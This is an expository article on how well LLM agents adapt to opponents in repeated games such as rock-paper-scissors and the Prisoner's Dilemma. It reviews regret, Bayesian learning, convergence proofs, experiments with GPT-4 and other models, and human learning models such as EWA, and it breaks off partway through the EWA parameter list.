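# Measuring whether LLM agents adapt sensibly to opponents across long repeated interactions

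## Repeated games, opponents and what a language model brings to them

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds. Economists and psychologists have used such games since 1950 to study how people learn about one another. In recent years, researchers have replaced one or both players with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to know whether the model adapts to its opponent or plays as its training disposed it to, whoever the opponent is. A model that adapts uses the record of earlier rounds, so it plays differently against an opponent that has cheated than against one that has cooperated.

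### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Game theorists describe a simple game with a payoff matrix, a table of what each player earns for every combination of choices. The matrix below is for rock-paper-scissors, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and -1 for a loss. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used these values to compare language models with people in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Each cell shows only the row player's points. The rules are the same for both players, so swapping their moves gives the column player's points. For example, if the row player chooses paper and the column player chooses rock, the row player earns 3 points and the column player loses 1.

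| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | -1 | 3 |
| **Paper** | 3 | 0 | -1 |
| **Scissors** | -1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the column player throws rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%. Paper then earns the row player 3 × 0.5 - 1 × 0.2 = 1.3 points a round on average, while scissors earns 0.4 and rock 0.3. Paper is the best response, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the opponent is likely to do.

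A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move earns two thirds of a point on average, so no strategy does better than another. But a player who randomises evenly also earns two thirds of a point on average against any other opponent, including the one above who favours rock, from whom a player could earn 1.3. Equilibrium play is safe but does not depend on the opponent, so a model that matched it perfectly would not show whether it can adapt.

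People often try to outwit the other player instead of playing this way, as Brockbank and Vul (2024) note in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*. Wang and colleagues took their payoffs and human data from that experiment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' interests partly agree. In the usual story, two arrested partners can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Each cell of this matrix gives both payoffs, the row player's first.

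| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, earning 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 point when mutual cooperation would give each 3. The payoffs also satisfy a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lists for the usual form of the repeated game: mutual cooperation earns at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points per round.

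### What repetition adds

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form 100 times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he already distinguished in those few sentences between games with a known last round and games that might go on indefinitely.

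If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. Round 99 then has no influence on round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, this reasoning has no starting point. The strategy GRIM cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. If the chance of another round is always δ, cooperating with a GRIM player has an expected payoff of 3/(1 - δ), while defecting from the start has an expected payoff of 5 + δ/(1 - δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more.

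A choice in a repeated game earns points now and also enters the history, which the opponent may act on later. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, constant defection against it earns 104 points and constant cooperation earns 300. The best possible score is 302, from cooperating until the last round and defecting there. Against a player who always cooperates, constant defection earns 500. An agent that correctly predicts each move and picks the reply that earns the most in that round can therefore lose many points over the whole game, so "best response" has to mean a best response to the opponent's whole rule.

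### Four kinds of opponent

What counts as sensible play depends on who sits on the other side, and experiments use opponents of four kinds.

A fixed random opponent draws every move from the same probabilities, whatever has happened so far. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses repeated games in which such an opponent chooses between actions A and B, and the model has to infer the hidden probabilities. Counting the opponent's moves is enough to estimate them, but a precise estimate takes many rounds. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten rounds has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and one from a hundred rounds still has a standard error of 5. A model that adapts little in the early rounds may therefore be right to do so.

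A patterned opponent chooses each move by a rule based on its own earlier moves, such as cycling through rock, paper and scissors. Counting how often it plays each move works badly here, because each appears a third of the time and the totals look like equilibrium play. Yet anyone who looks at the order can predict the next move.

A reactive opponent, such as tit-for-tat, also follows a fixed rule, but its moves depend on the other player's. One of the programs in the rock-paper-scissors study copies the player's last move, so the player can beat it by choosing whatever beats their own previous move. Wang and colleagues class patterned and reactive programs together as "nonadaptive", and their seven nonadaptive programs follow their rules 90% of the time. Even if the player lost every round in which the program broke its rule, a player who knew the rule would average 2.6 points a round.

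A learning opponent changes its play as it gathers evidence about the player. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs that looked for regularities in the participant's moves and exploited them. To avoid losing, participants had to notice how they themselves were predictable, and stop. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, go a step further with an opponent that takes into account what the player expects of it. (Economists rank such steps under the name of level-k reasoning.)

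A player cannot always tell from the history of play which kind of opponent it faces. After twenty rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation have produced the same history. The player could distinguish them only by defecting, and tit-for-tat would retaliate. A model that keeps cooperating may have failed to notice that it could exploit its opponent, or it may have judged that testing this was too risky.

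### How a test runs

Nearly all the experiments use the same loop, which Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The researchers turn the payoff matrix into written rules. Each round, they send the model a prompt containing the rules, the history so far and a question, and the model outputs a choice. They add both players' choices and scores to the history before the next round. Akata and colleagues ran ten rounds per game. Wang and colleagues ran 300 rounds per game. Each of their models played 20 games against each of 15 programs, making 90,000 choices per model.

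In the 300-round version, every round is a separate query. The prompt contains the rules and, for each past round, both players' moves and the outcome. The model's earlier reasoning is not kept, so unlike a person, it must work out the opponent again each round from this record. This affects how to interpret a rising win rate, because the model is the same in round 200 as in round 2, but its prompt contains a longer record.

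Any adaptation has to happen in context, meaning through the text of the prompt, because playing the game doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training and determine its output. Researchers could retrain the model between rounds, but *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which deals with repeated negotiation, counts reliance on such updates as a drawback when an agent has to adapt while in use. Adapting in context has a great advantage for experimenters because the history is only text. They can change the opponent's past moves, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's next choice changes.

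Small differences in the prompt matter. Brockbank and Vul told their human participants that the program's strategy was fixed. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print for the models doesn't include this information, although they otherwise matched the two conditions closely. Sobotka and colleagues warn in their prompt that players may adapt, but the opponent never does. Anyone who took that warning seriously would have good reason to discount old rounds.

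### Updating or anchoring

Two hypotheses can explain what a model does in this loop. Under the updating hypothesis, the model starts with an expectation about the opponent, revises it as the history grows, and bases its choices on the revised expectation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a formal version, in which the model treats the history as data and predicts the opponent by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. The argument requires that the model not start by assigning zero probability to something the opponent might do, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

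The anchoring hypothesis is that the model stays closer to its prior (what it expects or tends to do before it has any evidence about this opponent) than the evidence warrants. At the extreme, the history makes no difference to what the model does. Akata and colleagues found this in several small open models from 2023, which picked whichever option the prompt listed first more than 95% of the time, and they left those models out of their main experiments.

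Priors have many sources, including the names of the moves. In rock-paper-scissors, people favour "rock" as an opening move. Sohail and colleagues renamed the three moves J, Q and Z because earlier work had found language models biased in the ordinary version of the game. Neutral labels help, but Sobotka and colleagues still found consistent preferences for particular action letters in the open models they tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss).

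Both hypotheses can be partly true of one model, even within a single reply. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's written reasoning in round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates. The model starts out biased toward cooperation. As it goes through the history, it gives a higher probability to "this opponent always cooperates", and soon afterwards it switches its intended move to defection.

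A model can also learn to predict its opponent without changing its own choices. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, a model released in 2023, play a coordination game in which both players score only if they pick the same option, with 10 points for the one who prefers that option and 7 for the other. The opponent alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the opponent's choices, GPT-4 got the alternation right from round 5 onwards. Yet when it only had to choose, it picked its own favourite every time, which yields an average of 5 points a round, compared with 8.5 for matching the opponent's alternation. When the researchers made GPT-4 predict before choosing, it began to alternate. Poor play therefore does not prove that a model has failed to read its opponent.

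Good play does not prove that it has succeeded, either. Take ten invented rounds of rock-paper-scissors (R, P and S):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | R | P | S | S | R | P | S | R | P | S |
| Model | R | P | S | R | P | S | R | P | S | R |
| Result for model | tie | tie | tie | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |

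This looks like learning. The model scores 21 points, all after a slow start, while random play averages 6.7. The opponent "upgrades", in the terminology of *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which means it plays the move that beats its own previous one, except in round 4, when it repeats scissors. An updating model might try the moves in turn for four rounds, detect that the opponent usually upgrades, and from round 5 play whatever beats the predicted move. This strategy would produce exactly the bottom row of choices.

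A model that ignores the opponent's moves can also win. Suppose it starts with rock and then always plays the move that beats its own last move. For the first three rounds it plays the same moves as the opponent and ties. Then the opponent falls one step behind in the cycle, and the model wins every round after that by luck.

A second slip by the opponent would distinguish the two versions of the model, whereas more rounds of the same kind would not. If the opponent repeats scissors in round 11, both versions play paper and lose. In round 12, the updating version expects rock and plays paper again, while the habit-driven version plays scissors. Editing the opponent's row in the prompt would distinguish them sooner. The habit is plausible. Wang and colleagues searched for short computer programs that reproduce each player's choices, and the one they selected for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google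 model, includes a bias toward the move that beats the player's own last move. That program also tracks the opponent's moves, so it combines both explanations.

The distinction matters in practice wherever an agent meets the same counterpart repeatedly. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* points out that a fixed policy can be far too cautious in repeated negotiation because it never uses what earlier deals revealed. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, and in Cournot competition, where rival firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price. Rivals in such markets may also be revising their strategies, so an agent can end up adapted to a strategy its rival no longer uses.

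## Standards for sensible adaptation

An agent can understand its opponent and still choose badly, or win without understanding its opponent. Researchers therefore need a standard for judging its play that doesn't depend on luck. Theorists have proposed several conflicting standards, so the same hundred moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be faultless by one and very poor by another.

### What each standard requires

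In round t the agent chooses a move aₜ, the opponent chooses bₜ, and the agent earns u(aₜ, bₜ). A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each next move after every possible history hₜ.

The most demanding standard is a best response to the opponent's true strategy s. Over the whole game, the agent should use the strategy f that maximises

V(f, s) = E[ Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over any chance moves. When the opponent is a short program, researchers can compute this maximum and use it as a ceiling for scores. But an agent that doesn't know s can't reliably reach the ceiling from round 1, so falling short of it proves little by itself.

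Bayesian updating concerns how fast the agent should learn about s. The agent starts with a list of opponent types and a prior weight for each. After every move it multiplies the weight of type k by the probability which that type gave to the move, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

wₖ(t+1) ∝ wₖ(t) × sₖ(bₜ | hₜ).

An agent playing rock-paper-scissors might be 99% sure that its opponent throws at random. It gives the remaining 1% to a type that cycles through rock, paper and scissors 90% of the time and otherwise plays one of the other two moves. Each move that fits the cycle multiplies the odds of the cycling type by 0.9 ÷ (1/3) = 2.7. After five such moves in a row, that type has a probability of 59%, and after eight, 97%. An agent that still expects random play at that point is anchored, if its prior really was 1%. With a prior of one in a million, it would need fourteen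 such moves to reach even odds. The weakness of this standard is that almost any slow learning is consistent with a strong enough prior.

Regret needs no list of types. It compares what the agent earned with what the best single move would have earned against the moves that the opponent actually made:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) - Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm "no-regret" if R(T) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the opponent does. Average regret per round then shrinks towards zero or falls below it. But regret compares the agent with the best fixed move, which can score poorly. Against an opponent that cycles perfectly through rock, paper and scissors, every fixed move averages two thirds of a point a round. An agent that throws at random has roughly zero regret there, although exploiting the cycle would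 earn 3 points a round. The paper also defines dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best move in each round and would expose this failure.

Safety sets a floor. An agent is safe if, on average, it earns at least

v = max over p of min over b of u(p, b),

where p is a mixture of its own moves. This is the most it can guarantee against an opponent bent on hurting it. With the payoffs used in this report, v is two thirds of a point in rock-paper-scissors and 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unconditional cooperation is unsafe, since a constant defector holds it to zero. Tit-for-tat is very nearly safe. It scores zero only when the opponent defects against its cooperation, and it then defects until the opponent has paid it 5 points by cooperating, so its total never falls more than one point below one per round. A no-regret agent is also safe in the long run, because some fixed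 move always earns at least v against the opponent's overall frequencies.

Convergence to equilibrium is a standard for pairs of players. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. Economists like this standard because it predicts where play will settle. It can be the wrong goal for a single agent facing a fixed program, as in rock-paper-scissors.

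### An opponent that never forgives

Take 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, against GRIM, which never cooperates again after a single defection.

| Agent's play | Points | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 302 | 198 | -2 |

The cooperator faces 100 cooperative moves. Always defecting against those moves would have earned 500 points instead of 300, so its regret is 200. The defector faces one cooperative move and then 99 defections. No fixed move does better against that sequence than defection, so its regret is zero. Regret therefore ranks the defector, with 104 points, above the cooperator, with 300. The cooperator could not actually have earned 500 points, because GRIM would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, but the regret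 formula holds the opponent's moves fixed while it changes the agent's.

Policy regret repairs this by letting the opponent react:

P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) - Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where bₜ(a) is the move the opponent would have made in round t if the agent had played a from the start. Constant cooperation would have earned 300 and constant defection 104. The defector therefore has a policy regret of 196 and the cooperator has none. The last row of the table is slightly negative because that agent beats both constant policies. It is the true best response.

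An agent can achieve low ordinary regret against GRIM only by playing badly. An agent that cooperates for k rounds and then always defects has a regret of 2k. To keep its average regret over 100 rounds at or below 0.1, it can cooperate for at most five rounds, which gives it at most 114 points.

No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose the opponent is either GRIM or a perverse program that cooperates in round 1, then plays the opposite of the agent's first move in every later round. An agent that opens with cooperation ends up at least 398 points behind constant defection against the perverse program. An agent that opens with defection ends up at least 196 points behind constant cooperation against GRIM. By the time the agent can tell the two opponents apart, it can no longer avoid the loss. Probing loses far fewer points against opponents that forgive. For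 example, an agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation loses a single point. How much probing is sensible therefore depends on the agent's prior over the opponents it has reason to expect.

### Rational learning and its limits

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic result that play in infinitely repeated games can settle down when players update their beliefs about each other and respond well to them. In the two-player version, each player knows its own payoffs, holds private beliefs about the other's strategy and plays a best response to those beliefs. The crucial assumption is that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using (a "grain of truth"). Under these conditions, the players eventually predict each other's future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium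 of the repeated game.

The grain of truth assumption can limit how many bad forecasts a player makes. Suppose the opponent follows a deterministic rule to which the player gives a prior weight of 1%. Whenever the player's forecast gives the opponent's actual move a probability below one half, Bayes' rule more than doubles the weight on the true rule. A weight of 1% can double only six times without passing 100%, so the player makes at most six such errors, however long the game lasts. The assumption is sufficient for learning to predict well, but not necessary. Someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely gives zero probability to any exact value, and still learns to predict the coin well.

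A player can predict its opponent's every move, though, and still be wrong about how the opponent would have responded to different play. For example, a player might think its opponent is probably GRIM, with a 10% chance that it cooperates unconditionally, in a game that continues after each round with probability 0.9. Cooperating forever earns 30 points in expectation. Defecting earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against GRIM, or 17.6 on average, so the player should keep cooperating unless it thinks the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 44%. If the opponent is in fact an unconditional cooperator, the two cooperate forever, as two GRIM players in equilibrium would. The player's forecasts are all correct, but it never learns that defecting would have been the best response to its opponent's true strategy.

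The grain of truth assumption is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes John Nachbar's 1997 result that it can contradict the other assumption, that players best-respond after every possible history. Roughly, a player who considers a broad set of possible opponent strategies has to play something more complicated than those strategies to exploit them. An opponent who considers a similar set will then have left out the player's actual strategy. Adding the missing strategy to the set only makes the best response more complicated again.

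*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A player's forecast changes its own behaviour, the opponent adapts in response, and the forecast becomes wrong. This matters for games between language models because the payoff matrix in the prompt may not capture what a model's training disposes it to favour. For example, a model that leans strongly towards cooperation behaves like a player whose payoffs are unknown to its opponent.

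Finally, experiments have a limited number of rounds. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang, 1995) found that in long but finite games, Kalai and Lehrer's condition on beliefs doesn't ensure even approximate equilibrium play. In a finite game, the condition requires little more than that players can apply Bayes' rule. By the calculation above, a player that starts with a weight of one in a million on the true rule could make nineteen bad forecasts before its beliefs catch up, so a ten-round game could end first.

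### A convergence proof for language models

Kang's 2026 paper adapts this theory to language models. A language model generates its output by random sampling, so it doesn't choose the exact best response every time, and Kang therefore sets a weaker standard. A "reasonably reasoning" agent must update its beliefs about the opponent by Bayes' rule. In addition, for every ε above zero, there must be a round after which its plan for the rest of the game is always within ε of the best plan, judged by its own beliefs. The second condition allows the agent to play badly for a long time at the start. It also applies only to histories that the players actually reach, a relaxation that Kang takes from work by Thomas Norman in 2022 and uses to avoid Nachbar's contradiction.

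That relaxation doesn't work for every game. Norman identified a class, called MM* games, in which learning and optimising still conflict, and Kang excludes them. A game belongs to the class if every player who commits to a single move does worse than the safe payoff v when the opponent plays the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, any committed move loses and scores -1, below the safe payoff of two thirds, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem does apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who commits to defection gets 1 point, exactly the safe payoff.

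As a model of how a language model decides, Kang proposes posterior-sampling best response, or PS-BR. The agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis as if it were certain. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from acting on a single draw is at most

1 - Σₖ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the agent's probability for hypothesis k. This is the chance that two independent draws would disagree. For beliefs split evenly between two hypotheses, the bound is 0.5. At 90% against 10% it is 0.18, and at 99% against 1% it is about 0.02. As the agent grows more certain, the randomness stops mattering.

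In the proof, the grain of truth makes each agent's predictions accurate along the actual course of play, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Kang also assumes that each agent considers a finite set of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and that the evidence eventually moves almost all the weight onto strategies with the same consequences for the agent's future payoffs as the true one. The loss from sampling then shrinks to zero, and each agent plays an almost optimal reply to an almost accurate model of its opponent.

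That isn't yet an equilibrium, because an agent may be wrong about what the opponent would do after a deviation that never happens. Kang therefore constructs a second pair of strategies that prescribes the same moves as the real pair as long as nobody deviates. If one agent deviates, the other responds as the deviating agent had expected. Each agent already believed it wouldn't gain by deviating, and in the constructed pair that belief is correct, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium. Small errors in prediction require a further limiting argument. The resulting theorem is that, with probability one, future play eventually becomes and stays arbitrarily close to the play of some approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't bound how many rounds this takes or determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

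A simpler agent that predicts only the opponent's next move and picks the best response to it for that round has a weaker guarantee. Its play converges to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

### Self-play in five games

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model from February 2026, playing against a copy of itself. The five games were:

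- a coordination game in which the players prefer different options;
- a Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a pricing game between shops that can charge the regular price, run a promotion or start a price war;
- a game between a helper and a recipient who can work or shirk;
- a market in which a seller chooses the quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after each round with probability 0.75. Kang ran 20 games per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

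Three procedures for choosing moves used the same model. In the "Base" condition, the model named a move directly, with its reasoning mode switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's move before choosing its own, the method that helped GPT-4 alternate in Akata and colleagues' coordination game. In the third, PS-BR, the model picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a menu, and ordinary code simulated candidate replies and chose the move.

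The loosest measure counts any move pair from a single-round equilibrium or from the cooperative one. All three procedures scored 100% on it almost everywhere. The exception was Base, which scored 0% in the quality market, so in every scored round the buyer either bought bad goods or refused good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so even two agents that always defect score 100%.

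Next, Kang's prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and told the model to expect strongly that the opponent would follow it. PS-BR kept to that equilibrium in at least 99.5% of the scored rounds in each of the five games, while Base and predict-then-act did so in 0%. The theory predicts this gap, because an agent that expects cooperation and looks one round ahead will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Kang also hid the payoffs and agents had to infer them from noisy private rewards, PS-BR scored between 73% and 79%, while the other two never exceeded 15%.

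These results aren't evidence that the model adapts, because the prompt had already named the strategy to expect. A model that returned that label every round, regardless of the history, would have produced the same cooperation, since the code did the planning and a formula estimated the hidden payoffs. The experiment does show that a planner that looks beyond the next round can sustain cooperation when it starts with the right belief.

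The theorem doesn't show that any real model satisfies its conditions, and there are reasons to doubt each one. Support for the updating condition comes mainly from research that finds approximately Bayesian behaviour in stable, repetitive settings, but direct measurements in games have found clear departures from it. Kang verifies the learning assumption on specific menus of strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma menu contains a GRIM strategy and seven constant or cyclical rules, but leaves out unconditional cooperation, which a record of mutual cooperation could never distinguish from GRIM. The requirement of near-optimal play is also demanding. A model that makes random slips at a constant rate loses a constant amount, so it fails the condition for every ε smaller than that loss. GPT-4 correctly predicted an alternating opponent but kept choosing its own favourite option, which shows that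 a model can learn to forecast without learning to respond.

### Where models reached low regret, and where they failed

Regret avoids these difficulties because researchers can compute it from the moves alone. Park and colleagues measured it in models from 2023 and 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their results are out of date as a guide to what models can do, though their methods remain useful.

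In most of their tests, a model repeatedly divided its probability between two actions, then saw each action's loss. Some sequences of losses were random, and others followed a straight line or a wave. The prompt included the past losses but gave no advice on how to use them and didn't mention regret. A finite experiment can't show what happens in the limit, so the researchers used two statistical checks. One tests whether average regret falls in more rounds than chance would explain. The other fits a line to log regret against log time, where a slope below 1 suggests that regret is growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

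By these checks, GPT-4 had low regret in most cases, sometimes lower than standard no-regret algorithms. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open models did worse. GPT-4o learned slowly in the longest runs, which lasted 500 rounds and gave it only the running total of losses for each action. Its slopes for the two kinds of random losses were 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard algorithm that favours actions with low total losses while keeping its choices spread out. Doubling the number of rounds reduces average regret by about 10% at a slope of 0.85 and by about 24% at 0.60.

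The researchers also had models play each other in six standard types of game and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Regret again grew slowly in most cases. Here too, each model saw what each of its moves would have earned against the others' strategies. A model can choose the move with the best record without knowing who its opponents are or how they think, so these results provide little evidence about opponent modelling.

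Park and colleagues then looked for sequences on which the models would do badly. A player who always picks the action with the lowest total loss can do very badly when the better action alternates every round. GPT-4 avoided this because it detected the alternation. The researchers then made the pattern noisier: the worse action gave a loss of between 9 and 10 points, while the better action's loss started at 10 and declined gradually. In this test they could no longer reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to time, either for GPT-4 or for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Choosing at random would have kept average regret close to zero. If regret did grow steadily, the models must have picked the worse action more than half the time, as would happen if a player kept switching to whichever action did better in the previous round.

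The same negative result held against an adversary that saw the model's probabilities and assigned a 10-point loss to whichever action the model favoured. A model that puts 80% on one action loses 8 points a round against this adversary. Some fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so regret grows by at least 3 points a round. Only a player close to 50-50 keeps regret low. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors follows the same logic. A confident forecast does the most harm against this kind of adversary.

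Park and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models approximate a noisy best response to total past losses, which is closely related to fictitious play, a method economists have used to model people. They prove that training on human decisions could produce this behaviour under certain assumptions, though they had no access to GPT-4's training data. They also trained small transformers, the type of network underlying language models, directly to minimise regret, and these handled both of the hard sequences. Because this training changes the weights, it is a remedy for poor adaptation in context but does not show that language models adapt well in context without it.

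### How the format of the history changes play

The same model can look like a good or a bad learner depending on how researchers describe past rounds to it. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested this in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. They had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds, following an earlier experiment with human drivers.

The study's first game has two routes, and using one costs 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it. Each driver starts a round with 400 points and keeps what is left. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone keeps 100. If 17 drivers take the same route, each keeps only 20. Any one of them would have kept 170 by switching, so the regret for that round is 150. The study always measures regret against the best route in that round, so it is a version of dynamic regret.

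The second game adds a bridge between the routes. Taking the bridge is never worse for an individual driver, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 take it and each keeps only 40. The bridge makes everyone poorer, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

Goodyear and colleagues tried eight prompt formats, combining three choices. Each prompt contained either the full chat, including the model's own earlier replies, or a compact list of past rounds; either the agent's payoffs or its regret; and either everyone's route choices or only the agent's own. The table shows the average number of drivers on the bridge.

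| Information about past rounds | Full chat | Compact list |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The human drivers averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms about 13.8. Changing the format alone therefore moved GPT-4o from far below the human average to well above it. In the first game, each route averaged close to nine drivers under nearly every format, but the numbers swung widely between rounds. With the full chat, the quieter road carried only about 15% of drivers in a typical round, against about 40% with the compact list and 50% in equilibrium. Agents saw a crowded road, moved to the other one together and crowded that instead. The compact list reduced regret in this game by a factor of four to five. After informally reading the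 replies, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that agents with the full chat reacted mostly to the previous round.

Play came closer to equilibrium when agents had less information about other drivers, but this may not mean that they adapted better to them. The bridge is the best choice whatever the other drivers do, so an agent can find it without modelling them. Showing regret also nearly gives away the answer, because it reveals how much better the best route would have been. Ranking formats by distance from equilibrium can therefore favour a prompt from which the agent could learn almost nothing about its opponents, and in the bridge game it also favours lower earnings.

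Park and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about summaries. They tested GPT-4 on losses that alternated for a while and then settled in favour of one action. With the complete record of losses, it did better than any fixed action. With a summary, its regret was far higher and exceeded that of the standard algorithms. But the two studies mean different things by a summary. Goodyear and colleagues' list keeps the result of every round and drops the model's old replies, while Park and colleagues' summary keeps only the total for each action, which erases the order of events. An opponent that alternates and one that moves at random can produce the same totals, so a model that receives only totals can't tell them apart.

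## Models of how people learn in repeated games

Regret and the other standards measure how well an agent plays, but not how it chooses its moves. To study that, researchers use models that economists and psychologists built to describe people. Each model turns a history of play into a probability for every possible next move, so researchers can apply it to an LLM's choices as easily as to a person's. The models differ mainly in whether the player tracks their own payoffs, the opponent's moves, or how the opponent reasons.

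### Payoffs and frequencies

The simplest assumption is reinforcement, in which players repeat moves that have earned high payoffs. In the rule that the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, every move has a score, and players choose moves with probabilities proportional to the scores. After each round they add their payoff to the score of the move they played, and older payoffs may fade. Players don't need to know the rules of the game, or even that they have an opponent. Scores can't be negative, so suppose we add one point to each of the payoffs used so far, which makes a win at rock-paper-scissors worth 4 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. A player who starts with a score of 1 for each move and wins with paper raises paper's score to 5 and its probability from one third to 71%. A player who starts with the same scores and loses with rock adds zero, so the probabilities stay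 the same.

Reinforcement models predict behaviour poorly in games where most players earn nothing. In the "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins a prize. The losers receive no payoff to reinforce their choices, yet people's numbers fall quickly. Camerer, Ho and Chong's *Behavioural Game Theory* describes an experiment in which half the players chose between 1 and 10 by the fifth round. Reinforcement models predict much slower learning.

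Weighted fictitious play assumes that players predict an opponent's next move from the frequencies of past moves, then choose the best response. A move made n rounds before the latest one has weight φⁿ, where φ lies between 0 and 1. If the opponent has played rock, rock and then paper, a player with φ = 1, which is ordinary fictitious play, expects rock with probability two thirds and responds with paper. At φ = 0.3, the weights are 0.09, 0.3 and 1, so the player expects paper with probability 72% and responds with scissors. At φ = 0, only the last move counts, which economists call Cournot best response.

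These calculated beliefs stand in for what players expect. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* makes this point and measures players' beliefs by asking them directly.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Reinforcement ignores what other moves would have earned, while fictitious play counts those forgone payoffs as heavily as real ones. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two in a model known as EWA. It gives each move j an attraction Aⱼ and also tracks the player's amount of experience, N. After round t, in which the opponent plays bₜ, the experience weight becomes

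N(t) = φ(1 - κ) N(t - 1) + 1,

and each attraction becomes

Aⱼ(t) = [ φ N(t - 1) Aⱼ(t - 1) + wⱼ u(j, bₜ) ] / N(t).

Here u(j, bₜ) is what move j earns against bₜ. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the move that the player made and δ for every other move. A logit rule then turns attractions into probabilities for the next round:

Pⱼ(t + 1) = exp(λAⱼ(t)) / Σₖ exp(λAₖ(t)).

Four parameters and a starting value control the learning:

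- δ is the weight on forgone payoffs. (It has nothing to do with the δ used earlier for the chance of another round.) At 0, players learn only from what they received. At 1, they learn as much from what they could have received.
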